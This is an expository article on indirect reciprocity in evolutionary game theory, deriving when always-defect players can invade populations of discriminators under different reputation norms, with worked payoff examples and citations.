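# Unconditional defection as a test of reputation norms in evolutionary cooperation games

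## The donation game, reputations and the always-defect player

In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others. The reward for helping comes from a third party who saw or heard about it, and the recipient may never return the help. The biologist Richard Alexander argued in the 1970s and 1980s that human moral systems rest on this kind of exchange, and evolutionary game theorists have studied it with mathematical models since the late 1990s. In these models, each player follows a fixed rule of behaviour, and rules that earn more become more common over time. The main worry is free riding. A player who takes help but never gives any avoids the whole cost of helping, so a theory of cooperation through reputation has to explain why such players, usually called always-defect or ALLD, do not take over.

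### The donation game

Two players meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$ to itself, with $b > c > 0$. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. Helping counts as cooperation (C) and refusing as defection (D). The examples below use $c = 1$ and $b = 3$. One act of help then leaves the pair 2 points better off and the donor 1 point worse off, so in a single meeting the donor does best to refuse.

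If the two players swap roles and play again, the two games add up to a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-person model of cooperation. If both help, each gets $b - c$, and if both refuse, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper gets $-c$ and the other gets $b$. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, sets the game up this way for direct reciprocity, where the same two people meet repeatedly and can reciprocate. Models of indirect reciprocity instead draw donors and recipients at random from a large population, so two given players almost never meet twice, and a donor's choice can affect the donor's own future only through reputation.

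For reputation models Sigmund gives every player two interactions per round, one as donor and one as recipient, with different partners. All payoffs below follow that convention. A player's payoff per round is therefore

$$b \times (\text{chance of receiving help}) - c \times (\text{chance of giving help}).$$

If everyone cooperates, each player earns $b - c = 2$ per round. If everyone defects, each earns 0. A lone defector among unconditional cooperators earns 3, and a lone unconditional cooperator among defectors earns −1. Some papers define a round differently. For example, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, make each player either donor or recipient in a given round, with probability one half each. This halves every payoff but doesn't change how players rank.

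### Reputations and norms

In most of these models, a reputation is either good or bad. A norm has two parts, an action rule and an assessment rule. Donors use the action rule to decide whether to cooperate, given the reputations involved, and observers use the assessment rule to decide what reputation to give the donor afterwards.

If the donor considers only the recipient's reputation, there are four possible action rules. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) help everyone and ALLD players help no one. Discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and the fourth rule, which researchers rarely use, does the reverse. If donors also consider their own reputation, there are 16 possible rules. One of these is the contrite discriminator, who acts like an ordinary discriminator when in good standing but helps everyone when in bad standing, to make amends.

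Assessment rules differ in how much the observer takes into account, and the literature sorts them by "order":

- A first-order rule looks only at what the donor did.
- A second-order rule also looks at the recipient's reputation.
- A third-order rule adds the reputation that the donor had before acting.

Since every input and every verdict has two values, there are 4 possible rules of the first kind, 16 of the second and 256 of the third (each count includes the simpler rules). The rule called Standing, for example, needs the third order. Under it, good players stay good unless they refuse to help a good recipient, while bad players become good if and only if they cooperate, whoever the recipient is. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) study games where both players act at once and let the verdict also depend on what the other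 player did, which gives 65,536 assessment rules.

Most of the argument about ALLD concerns second-order norms, because the second order is the lowest at which an observer can distinguish refusing a known free rider from refusing a decent neighbour. A first-order rule has to give both refusers the same reputation because they took the same action. The four norms that dominate the literature all pair an assessment rule with the discriminator's action rule. Under all four, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, and the norms differ only in how they assess behaviour toward bad recipients.

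| Norm | C towards good | D towards good | C towards bad | D towards bad | Justifies defection against the bad? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | no |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | yes |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | yes |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | no |

Two yes-or-no entries are enough to identify each norm. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) writes them as a pair of probabilities: the chance of a good reputation after helping a bad recipient, and the chance of one after refusing to help. Image scoring is (1, 0), Simple Standing (1, 1), Stern Judging (0, 1) and Shunning (0, 0). Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so it is strictly a first-order rule, although it fits in a second-order table.

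A discriminator in good standing who meets a bad recipient refuses to help. Under image scoring, that refusal gives the discriminator a bad reputation, so the next donor who follows the same rule will refuse to help them. Under Shunning, the discriminator gets a bad reputation whether they help or refuse. Under Simple Standing, they keep their good reputation either way. Under Stern Judging, they keep it only if they refuse, because helping a bad player is judged as bad.

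The idea that a refusal can be innocent is older than the mathematical models of image scoring. In a 1986 book, the economist Robert Sugden described a mutual insurance arrangement in which one randomly chosen group member needs help each round and all the others can contribute. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help a needy member who is in good standing. Refusing someone who has lost their standing does no damage. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* notes that this seems fairer than scoring, under which someone who rightly refuses may later go without help. Stern Judging came later. It emerged repeatedly when Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated selection within and between groups, and they named it in *Stern-Judging*.

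Excusing refusals to help bad recipients has a weakness, because observers see the refusal and the recipient but not the motive. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, an ALLD player who happens to draw a bad recipient gets the same good reputation as a discriminator who refuses on principle. If 5% of the population is bad, this happens to ALLD players in about one turn in twenty. Whether that is harmless depends on how many bad players there are and whether everyone agrees about who they are.

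### Errors, and whose opinion counts

If nobody made mistakes, a population of discriminators who all started with good reputations would keep them, and the norms in the table would behave identically. The last two verdict columns matter because some players have bad reputations, which well-meaning residents get only through errors.

Modellers usually include two kinds of error. An assessment error gives a donor the opposite of the reputation the norm prescribes. An implementation error turns an intended cooperation into a defection, for example because the donor lacks the means to help. Peña and colleagues set both rates at 2% for their main results. At those rates, a donor who means to help a good recipient ends up with a good reputation about 96% of the time, which is the chance that neither error occurs ($0.98 \times 0.98$) plus the small chance that both occur and cancel out. Implementation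 errors of this kind never affect an ALLD player, who never intends to help. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, define an action error that can flip either act, so a defector would occasionally help by accident. Glynatsi and colleagues add a third kind, the misperception of a defection as cooperation, on the grounds that defectors have a reason to misrepresent what they did.

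The effect of an error depends on whether everyone shares the same opinion of a player. Under public assessment, a single observer judges each interaction and passes the verdict to everyone, by gossip or through a central authority, so all players hold the same opinion even when it is wrong. A single number, the fraction of players in good standing, is then enough to describe all reputations, which is why so much of the theory assumes public assessment.

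Under private assessment, each observer keeps their own record, so the modeller has to track who thinks what of whom. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki show how one mistake can lead to a refusal and more bad opinions, using an example of three people who begin by thinking well of one another. The second helps the first, but the third mistakenly marks the second as bad. When the third later meets the second, the third refuses to help, which is justified in the third's own view. The other two still consider the second good, so they now consider the third bad for refusing to help a good person. Some models fall between public and private assessment. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, for instance, each group has one observer and one shared view, and different groups can disagree.

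### Invasion and stability

Researchers use all these models to study what happens when a few players in an established population start behaving differently. The established players are called residents and the newcomers mutants, whether the change comes from genes, imitation or experiment. A mutant strategy invades if it earns more than the residents do while it is rare. A strategy or norm is evolutionarily stable if its residents earn strictly more than every rare mutant that the modeller has considered. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in the early 1970s with a slightly more permissive definition that allows some ties, but the strict version is now common in reputation models.

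The calculation is much simpler when mutants are rare, because they meet almost only residents and are too few to change how many residents are in good standing. The modeller can first work out the residents' reputations as if there were no mutants, then find the share of mutants who would be in good standing under the residents' norm, and finally compare the average payoffs of residents and mutants. This assumes that reputations settle much faster than strategies spread.

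Besides invading or failing, a mutant can earn exactly the same as the residents. Glynatsi and colleagues describe a family of norms that guarantee this result. The simplest is Generous Scoring, where observers call every cooperation good and forgive a defection with a fixed probability, which is $1 - c/b$ when there are no errors. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, they forgive two defections out of three. Helping then raises a donor's chance of a good reputation by one third, and a good reputation brings a benefit of 3 in the next round, so the expected gain is exactly the 1 point that helping cost. ALLD players therefore do as well as everyone else, so selection neither spreads nor removes them, and in a finite population their number can rise by chance. Several cooperative populations break down through ties like this.

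A mutant can introduce a new way of judging others only under private assessment. Under public assessment, the community assigns reputations, so a lone mutant can change only how they act. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki make every player a discriminator who acts on their own opinions, so the counterpart of ALLD is a player who judges everyone bad. This player, whom they label ALLB, refuses to help anyone except the few they judge good because of an assessment error.

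### Why always-defect became the reference strategy

ALLD is used as a test partly for convenience. It requires no information about other players and no view about what is good, so a modeller can introduce the same mutant under any norm and compare the results. Its payoff is also simple. An ALLD player never pays $c$, so it earns $b$ times its chance of receiving help, which is the only unknown. Among discriminators under public assessment, that chance is the share of the time that the norm leaves an ALLD player in good standing, ignoring implementation errors.

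The other reason is that universal defection is itself stable, under any norm whatever. The proof is short. Suppose everyone plays ALLD. A player in good standing receives no help, and neither does a player in bad standing, so a good reputation is worth nothing. Glynatsi and colleagues express this through a quantity $\Delta v$, the difference in long-run payoff between a player who is now good and one who is now bad. Defection is the better choice in a given situation when

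$$[R(C) - R(D)]\,\Delta v < c,$$

where $R(C)$ and $R(D)$ are the chances of a good name after cooperating and after defecting. The left side is what helping gains the donor through reputation, and the right side is what it costs. In a population of defectors $\Delta v = 0$, so the condition reads $0 < c$, which is true by assumption. It makes no difference which assessment rule the observers follow or how often they get it wrong. A mutant who helps in a fraction $x$ of its turns as donor earns $-cx$ per round while the residents earn 0.

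How much a mutant loses depends on the norm, because a lone discriminator among defectors helps only those in good standing, and the norm affects how many there are. Under image scoring and Shunning, every refusal is bad, so only assessment errors produce good defectors. With a 2% error rate, 2% of defectors are good and the discriminator loses 0.02 per round. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, refusing a bad recipient earns good standing. If a fraction $g$ of the defectors is good and observers err at rate $\mu$, the fraction that is good after the next round of refusals is $(1-g)(1-\mu) + g\mu$, which settles at $g = 1/2$ for any error rate below one half. Half the defectors are then in good standing although they never help anyone, and the discriminator loses 0.5 per round.

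The same calculation shows why the proof needs errors. With image scoring and no errors, every defector would have a bad reputation, so a discriminator would never find anyone to help and would earn 0, the same as the residents. Similarly, in direct reciprocity, Sigmund points out that always-defect is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense in repeated games, despite occasional claims that it is. A player who cooperates only after seeing the partner cooperate never does so among defectors, and therefore earns the same payoff as they do.

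Universal defection is also stable under private assessment. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested all 16 second-order assessment rules against one another and found ALLB stable at every benefit-to-cost ratio and every rate of assessment error. ALLD therefore matters as the strategy of a whole population as well as a mutant. Once cooperation has failed, the population keeps defecting, and single well-meaning newcomers cannot change that.

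Newcomers who arrive in numbers are another matter, since the proof covers only rare mutants. The classic calculation concerns tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. If $w$ is the probability that a pair will play another round, tit-for-tat grows among defectors once its share of the population exceeds

$$\frac{c(1-w)}{w(b-c)}.$$

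For $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $w = 0.9$, tit-for-tat wins if its share of the population is above about 5.6%, and defectors win if it is below.

### From tit-for-tat to image scores

That threshold comes from the work that first used ALLD as a benchmark. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas between pairs. They asked whether a cooperative strategy could get started among unconditional defectors, and whether it could keep defectors out once it was common. Later work on cooperation asked the same questions and also tested strategies against ALLD. As Sigmund recounts, Axelrod and Hamilton found that neither always-defect nor tit-for-tat can invade the other while rare, so the outcome depends on which is common initially.

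Extending the question to strangers took some years. In 1989 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled help that travels round a closed loop of people until it returns to the first giver, and concluded that this works only if the loops are small and long-lasting. In 1992 Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin let players of the repeated game occasionally watch a future partner before meeting them. Their "observer tit-for-tat" defects in the first round against anyone last seen defecting. Sigmund notes that if the chance of meeting the same partner again shrinks to zero, only this first-round rule remains, which is the same rule the discriminator follows. Pollock and Dugatkin had also found that the strategy could withstand defectors in that limit.

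Nowak and Sigmund (1998) established the field with the model in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Each player has a public score that starts at 0, rises by one each time the player helps and falls by one each time the player refuses. A strategy is a threshold $k$, and its user helps anyone whose score is at least $k$. In their simulation scores ran from −5 to +5, so a player with $k = -5$ helped everyone and a player with $k = +6$ helped nobody, which is ALLD. The simulation started with 100 players with random thresholds, drew 125 donor-recipient pairs per generation, set $b = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, and let players reproduce in proportion to their earnings. By generation 166 every surviving player used $k = 0$, the highest threshold that still lets newcomers receive help.

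Nowak and Sigmund report that about two interactions per lifetime can be enough for cooperation to prevail, even though a defector with two interactions is punished only if it is a donor first and a recipient second, a one-in-four chance. When the simulation included mutation, however, defectors kept coming back after players who help everyone had drifted in among the discriminators.

To see why, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the model to two scores and three types, ALLC, ALLD and discriminators, and most later papers have kept these types. ALLD's payoff is easy to calculate because it always defects. Suppose that discriminators cooperate with everyone in the first round. Over $N$ rounds, an ALLD player then collects $b$ from unconditional cooperators whenever it meets one, and $b$ from discriminators in the first round only. If unconditional cooperators and discriminators make up fractions $x_1$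 and $x_3$ of the population, its expected total is $Nbx_1 + bx_3$. In ten rounds with 10% unconditional cooperators and 80% discriminators, that comes to 5.4 points, of which 3 come from the unconditional cooperators. The field's best-known inequality comes from a version with incomplete information, in which cooperation can hold only if the probability of knowing the recipient's score exceeds $c/b$, or one in three in the running example.

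### What passing the test leaves open

A norm that resists invasion by ALLD may still be vulnerable to other strategies. Image scoring is the standard example, since it can keep out defectors but still lose to unconditional cooperators, who then let the defectors in. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show the same route in direct reciprocity, with a simulated population of 20 players who choose among ALLC, ALLD and tit-for-tat. ALLD cannot invade tit-for-tat directly. But ALLC and tit-for-tat earn the same payoff when no defectors are present, so chance alone can raise the number of unconditional cooperators until there are enough for defectors to exploit and spread.

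García and Traulsen also object to the choice of strategies. Two of those three are cooperative, which biases the result toward cooperation. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, average cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. Players who cooperate once and then always defect, which most modellers would leave out, could become about as common as ALLD. García and Traulsen advise keeping the small models and checking them against a full set of strategies of the same complexity. That seems right for reputation models too, since there are only 16 action rules and little excuse for leaving any out.

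Peña and colleagues paired all 16 action rules with all 65,536 assessment rules and examined the resulting 1,048,576 combinations in three classes of game: prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games (where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate) and stag hunts (where it is best to do whatever the partner does). As errors become rare, 114,688 of the combinations keep nearly everyone good and nearly everyone cooperating. About one in nine of these (12,800) resist ALLD in every game. Of those 12,800, only 4,608 also resist ALLC, and 256, or one in fifty, resist every mutant action rule.

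These figures overstate the problem for the donation game, because many of the later eliminations happen in the other two classes of game. A contrite discriminator, for example, can displace an ordinary one only in certain snowdrift games. The leading eight, a group of third-order norms that includes Simple Standing and Stern Judging, resist every mutant action rule in all prisoner's dilemmas, including the donation game, when reputations are public and errors are rare.

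Whether a norm resists ALLD is also a poor guide to how much its followers cooperate. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki note that Shunning can keep defectors out under public assessment, but with errors its followers never reach full cooperation, because anyone who deals with a bad player becomes bad too. The usual test never includes mutants who judge by a different norm, because under public assessment a mutant has to accept the community's verdicts.

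## When always-defect can invade if everyone agrees on reputations

Whether a lone ALLD player can invade a population of discriminators under public assessment depends on how often each type is in good standing. Under a second-order norm, a few lines of algebra are enough to compare their payoffs.

### The invasion condition

Let $h$ be the share of discriminators in good standing and $H$ the chance that the ALLD mutant is in good standing. Let $R(Y,A)$ be the chance, including errors, that observers call a donor good after action $A$ toward a recipient with reputation $Y$. For example, $R(B,D)$ is the chance of a good reputation after refusing to help a bad recipient. For now, the only errors are assessment errors.

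A discriminator receives help when it is in good standing and gives help when the recipient is in good standing. Each happens with probability $h$, so a discriminator earns $h(b-c)$ per round. The mutant receives help with probability $H$ and never gives any, so it earns $bH$.

To find $h$, follow a discriminator through one turn as donor. With probability $h$ the recipient is good and the discriminator helps. With probability $1-h$ the recipient is bad and the discriminator refuses. Once reputations have settled,

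$$h = h\,R(G,C) + (1-h)\,R(B,D).$$

The mutant meets the same mix of recipients but refuses all of them, so

$$H = h\,R(G,D) + (1-h)\,R(B,D).$$

The last term is the same in both equations. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$h - H = h\,[R(G,C) - R(G,D)].$$

The residents' lead over the mutant is $h(b-c) - bH$, or $b(h-H) - ch$, which becomes

$$h\,\{\,b\,[R(G,C) - R(G,D)] - c\,\}.$$

As long as $h$ is above zero, the discriminators earn more than ALLD exactly when

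$$b\,[R(G,C) - R(G,D)] > c.$$

The term that dropped out, $(1-h)R(B,D)$, is the credit a donor gets for refusing bad recipients. When everyone agrees on who is bad, discriminators and ALLD players get the same credit, whether the norm rewards such refusals fully, partly or not at all. So justified defection does not decide the direct contest between them, which depends on how they treat good recipients. The discriminator incurs the cost $c$ of helping and raises its own chance of a good reputation by $R(G,C) - R(G,D)$, while the ALLD player does neither.

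A supplement to *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) uses the same cancellation to compare discriminators and defectors under second-order norms in general. The cancellation no longer holds under private assessment, where a donor and an observer may disagree about whether the recipient was bad.

The benefit $b$ enters only once because a player typically has one turn as recipient before their next turn as donor, as Murase (2024) explains in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*. After acting as donor, the player gets a new reputation, which under a second-order norm does not depend on the old one. Being good instead of bad is therefore worth one extra $b$. In the notation of Glynatsi and colleagues, $\Delta v = b$, and their test for whether helping is worthwhile becomes the inequality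 above.

### The four norms in numbers

Take $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and an assessment error rate of $\mu = 0.05$. All four norms have the same values for actions toward good recipients, $R(G,C) = 0.95$ and $R(G,D) = 0.05$. They differ in $R(B,D)$, which is 0.95 under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, and 0.05 under image scoring and Shunning. Helping a bad recipient doesn't enter the calculation because neither type does it intentionally.

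| | Simple Standing, Stern Judging | Image scoring, Shunning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of residents in good standing, $h$ | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Part of $h$ earned with good recipients | 0.9025 | 0.475 |
| Part of $h$ earned with bad recipients | 0.0475 | 0.025 |
| Chance that ALLD is in good standing, $H$ | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Part of $H$ earned with good recipients | 0.0475 | 0.025 |
| Part of $H$ earned with bad recipients | 0.0475 | 0.025 |
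| Resident payoff per round | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| ALLD payoff per round | 0.285 | 0.15 |

The rows for bad recipients show the cancellation. Under Simple Standing, refusing bad recipients adds 0.0475 to the chance of good standing for both types. This is half of an ALLD player's total chance of good standing and a twentieth of a discriminator's.

ALLD earns almost twice as much under the two norms that excuse refusals as under the two that don't, but it is no closer to invading because the residents gain more. In every column, ALLD is in good standing one tenth as often as residents are. With assessment errors alone, the subtraction above gives $H = 2\mu h$, so this ratio depends on the error rate and not on how the norm treats bad recipients.

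All four norms also share one threshold. Since $R(G,C) - R(G,D) = 1 - 2\mu$, discriminators keep out ALLD when

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{1-2\mu},$$

which is about 1.11 at a 5% error rate. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, stated the condition in an equivalent form. They called $q = 1 - 2\mu$ the "social resolution", meaning the population's ability to tell good from bad, and showed that discriminating can be stable when $q > c/b$. If $\mu = 1/2$, reputations are coin flips and $q$ is zero. Their full condition also requires that the norm justify defection against bad recipients, because they tested discriminators against every other action rule. Image scoring passes the test against ALLD and fails that wider one, since an unconditional cooperator in the same population would earn 1.85 against the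 residents' 1.00.

With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, ALLD can invade only if observers get more than a third of their verdicts wrong. At an error rate of 40% under Simple Standing, for example, discriminators are in good standing 60% of the time and earn 1.20 on average, while an ALLD player is in good standing 48% of the time and earns 1.44. Error rates this high seem large for a small group, though perhaps not for a large one that relies on rumour.

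### How excusing refusals raises cooperation

Although the treatment of bad recipients doesn't decide who wins, it has a large effect on how much cooperation there is to defend. Solving the equation for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{R(B,D)}{1 - R(G,C) + R(B,D)}.$$

Discriminators help exactly when the recipient is good, so $h$ is also the rate of cooperation. With assessment errors only, $h$ equals $1-\mu$ if the norm justifies defection against bad recipients. If it doesn't, $h$ equals $1/2$, however rare the errors are.

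The one-half result holds even when mistakes are rare because image scoring and Shunning don't excuse refusals. Apart from errors, discriminators take on the reputation of whoever they met, so mistaken marks, both bad and good, pass from person to person. Since the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, the population drifts to an even split between good and bad reputations. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a bad mark doesn't spread beyond the person who received it.

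Rarer errors do slow the decline. If everyone starts with a good reputation and donates once per round, a 5% error rate under image scoring reduces the share with good reputations to 67% after ten rounds and 56% after twenty. With a 0.1% error rate, the share is still about 91% after a hundred rounds. Under Simple Standing with a 5% error rate, the share reaches its long-run level of 95% after one round. The payoff of 1.00 for image scoring is therefore a long-run figure, and groups whose members interact only a few times would do better.

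Invasion models usually skip this adjustment period and use the settled values. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, modeled the reputations of unconditional cooperators, defectors and discriminators as a system of differential equations. They proved that, for the four norms here and a fifth called Staying, reputations converge to a unique equilibrium for any fixed mix of the three types. This supports using the settled values, but it doesn't guarantee that reputations settle quickly compared with the spread of strategies. The assumption that they do is weakest for image scoring and Shunning.

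### When defectors are no longer rare

The condition so far covers a single mutant. If discriminators make up a share $z$ of the population and the rest play ALLD, only discriminators ever help anyone, so a good reputation is worth $bz$ instead of $b$. In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, which includes an implementation error rate $e_1$ and an assessment error rate $e_2$, discriminators earn more than defectors only if their share exceeds

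$$z = \frac{c}{(1-e_1)(1-2e_2)\,b}.$$

This is a tipping point above which discriminators take over and below which defectors do. It is the same under all four norms, since discriminators and defectors still treat bad recipients alike, and it is 37% in the running example. Errors can only raise it, so it is never lower than $c/b$. A rare ALLD player therefore cannot invade here, but a population that is already more than 63% ALLD will become entirely ALLD.

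Under Staying, the norm that Sasaki and colleagues proposed, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps whatever reputation they had. In a population of discriminators with 5% assessment errors, 95% of the residents are in good standing, while an ALLD player is in good standing only 5% of the time. The residents earn 1.90, as under Simple Standing, and ALLD gets only 0.15, as under image scoring. The cancellation does not occur here because a donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps their existing reputation, which is usually good if they are a discriminator and bad if they play ALLD. Discriminators need to make up only 2.8% of the population to overcome defectors.

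This is possible because the donor's earlier reputation affects the new one, which no second-order norm allows. Discriminators and ALLD players get the same credit for refusing to help bad recipients only when the norm ignores the donor's own reputation, and norms that consider it need a more general condition.

### Failed help and disguised refusals

Two further errors make the condition stricter: implementation errors, at a rate $\mu_e$, and defections that observers mistake for cooperation, at a rate $\epsilon_{DC}$.

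Suppose a discriminator intends to help a good recipient. If the attempt fails, observers see a refusal and judge accordingly, so the reputational advantage of intending to help shrinks by a factor of $1-\mu_e$. Failures also reduce the average cost paid and the average benefit received, but by the same factor, so this has no effect on the comparison. When observers mistake refusals for help, some of ALLD's refusals look good, and the advantage shrinks by another factor of $1-\epsilon_{DC}$. Multiplying the factors gives the threshold that Glynatsi and colleagues published for Simple Standing and Stern Judging:

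$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\mu_e)(1-\epsilon_{DC})}.$$

If all three error rates are 5%, the benefit must exceed 1.23 times the cost. The threshold rises to 2.60 times the cost at 20% each and 3.56 times at 25% each, which is more than the benefit in the running example. Assessment errors count double because they both hurt discriminators and help defectors. A failed attempt to help only loses the donor a good reputation, and a misread refusal only gives a good reputation to someone who didn't earn it.

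Glynatsi and colleagues derived this as the condition for resisting every rare mutant action rule. It matched their numerical results when they varied each error rate in a game with $b = 1$ and $c = 0.8$. If ALLD is the only mutant considered, the same threshold applies under image scoring and Shunning, because the argument involves only interactions with good recipients.

It is a little surprising that Simple Standing and Stern Judging share a threshold, because Stern Judging has usually done best in evolutionary simulations of the leading eight. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it does better because deviating from it reduces a player's payoff more. They set all three error rates to 10% and compared residents with the average of mutants using the 15 other possible action rules. The mutants fell further behind under Stern Judging, both when the cost of helping was low ($c = 0.2$, $b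 = 1$) and when it was high ($c = 0.6$).

That average does not apply to ALLD. The two norms differ only in how they treat help given to a bad recipient, which ALLD never gives. With assessment and implementation errors alone, ALLD falls short of the residents by exactly the same amount under both norms. When observers sometimes misread refusals, its shortfall is slightly smaller under Stern Judging, at 0.333 per round against 0.339 under Simple Standing for the settings just described with $c = 0.2$. The mutants that lose more under Stern Judging are those that help bad recipients, such as unconditional cooperators.

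Misread refusals also affect how many residents are in good standing. Under Stern Judging, a discriminator who refuses a bad recipient gets a bad reputation if observers mistake the refusal for help. Murase shows that this lowers cooperation below the level under Simple Standing, where observers approve of either action toward a bad recipient. The effect is small when misread refusals are uncommon. With 5% assessment errors and 10% misread refusals, cooperation is 94.5% under Stern Judging and 95% under Simple Standing.

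Image scoring does better with some of these mistakes than without them. If observers mistake 10% of refusals for help, some discriminators get credit for refusing bad recipients, which image scoring doesn't otherwise excuse, and the share in good standing rises from 50% to 74%. ALLD gets some undeserved credit too, but the residents' lead grows from 0.85 to 1.05 points per round. However, the mistakes also make the threshold stricter, so ALLD wins if they become common enough.

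### Missing information

People may also lack information rather than have wrong information. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compared two forms of missing information and got opposite results.

In their first model, observers see each act only with some probability, and an unseen act leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. This does not affect the stability condition. If observers see one act in four, each act is a quarter as likely to change the donor's reputation, but the reputation lasts four times as long and is worth four times as much, so the two effects cancel exactly. An ALLD player can refuse many times unseen, but once observers see a refusal, the bad reputation also lasts longer.

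In the other model, reputations fade. With probability $1-q_f$, neither the donor nor the observers know the recipient's reputation, and under a fully cooperative norm donors help such strangers. Defectors and cooperators both get help when their reputations are unknown, so a good reputation matters only a fraction $q_f$ of the time. When errors are rare, the condition becomes $b/c > 1/q_f$. If donors know half of all reputations, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, donors must know more than a third of reputations, the same requirement that Nowak and Sigmund found for image scoring with incomplete information.

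A similar threshold appears when individuals learn during their own lives instead of inheriting or copying a strategy. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) simulates agents under image scoring who always refuse to help bad recipients and learn by trial and error whether to help good ones. They see a recipient's reputation with probability $q$ and otherwise assume it is good. The agents switch from ALLD to discriminating when $\gamma q > c/b$, where $\gamma$ is the weight they give to the next payoff relative to the current one. In the running example, an agent who sees half of all reputations learns to help only if it values the next payoff at more than two thirds of the current one.

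### When nobody is left in good standing

Every version of the residents' lead over ALLD contains the factor $h$, so the lead falls to zero if $h$ does, however large the benefit of helping.

This can happen under image scoring and Shunning when help sometimes fails but observers almost never make mistakes. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) gives the share of discriminators in good standing under these two norms as

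$$h = \frac{u_a}{2u_a + u_x - 2u_xu_a},$$

where $u_a$ is the assessment error rate and $u_x$ the rate at which intended help fails. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging the share is

$$h = \frac{1-u_a}{1 + u_x - 2u_xu_a}.$$

The table uses $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ and lets 5% of intended help fail.

| Assessment error rate | $h$, image scoring and Shunning | Lead over ALLD | $h$, Simple Standing and Stern Judging | Lead over ALLD |
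| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.67 |

More accurate observers make cooperation harder to sustain under image scoring and Shunning. Every failed attempt to help creates a bad reputation, which spreads because discriminators who refuse to help bad recipients become bad themselves. A discriminator who meets a bad recipient can be judged good only by mistake. Without such mistakes, nothing offsets the failed attempts to help, and eventually everyone has a bad reputation.

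At that point discriminators refuse to help anyone. They behave like ALLD players and both earn nothing, so ALLD is neutral. The invasion condition $b[R(G,C)-R(G,D)] > c$ still holds (2.85 > 1), but it applies to encounters with good recipients, and there are none. Even at an assessment error rate of 0.1%, discriminators lead by only 0.03 points per round, which may be too little to outweigh chance in a small population.

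When failed help and misjudgement are both rare, the share of discriminators in good standing under image scoring and Shunning depends on the ratio of the two error rates. If the errors are equally common, the share is about a third, whether the rate is one in a hundred or one in a million. If failed help is ten times as common as misjudgement, the share is about one in twelve.

Unconditional cooperators change this result under image scoring, because they earn good reputations even by helping bad recipients. In Morsky and colleagues' equations, if 5% of attempts to help fail and there are no assessment errors, replacing a tenth of the discriminators with unconditional cooperators raises the share of good players from zero to about 66%. Under Shunning, the share stays at zero because players who meet a bad recipient get a bad reputation even if they help.

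## How always-defect reaches image scoring through unconditional cooperators

In the running example ($b = 3$, $c = 1$, 5% assessment errors), discriminators under image scoring earn 1.00 per round and a lone ALLD player earns 0.15, so ALLD cannot invade directly. But a lone unconditional cooperator (ALLC) earns 1.85, because it never damages its reputation by refusing to help. ALLC players therefore spread, and as they replace discriminators, fewer players refuse to help defectors.

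### When refusing a bad recipient pays

The algebra is almost the same as for ALLD. Let $H_C$ be the chance that a rare ALLC player is in good standing. It helps every recipient, so

$$H_C = h\,R(G,C) + (1-h)\,R(B,C).$$

Discriminators also help good recipients but refuse bad ones, so their equation has $R(B,D)$ in place of $R(B,C)$. Subtracting gives

$$H_C - h = (1-h)\,[R(B,C) - R(B,D)].$$

The ALLC player earns $bH_C - c$ and the discriminators earn $h(b-c)$. The discriminators' lead is therefore

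$$(1-h)\,\{\,c - b\,[R(B,C) - R(B,D)]\,\},$$

which is positive exactly when

$$b\,[R(B,C) - R(B,D)] < c.$$

A discriminator who refuses a bad recipient saves $c$. The left side is the reputational loss from refusing instead of helping. Only encounters with bad recipients matter here, while the contest with ALLD depends only on encounters with good ones.

| Norm | $b[R(B,C)-R(B,D)]$ | Discriminators earn | ALLC earns | ALLD earns |
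| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | 2.70 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Simple Standing | 0 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 0.285 |
| Stern Judging | −2.70 | 1.90 | 1.715 | 0.285 |
| Shunning | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

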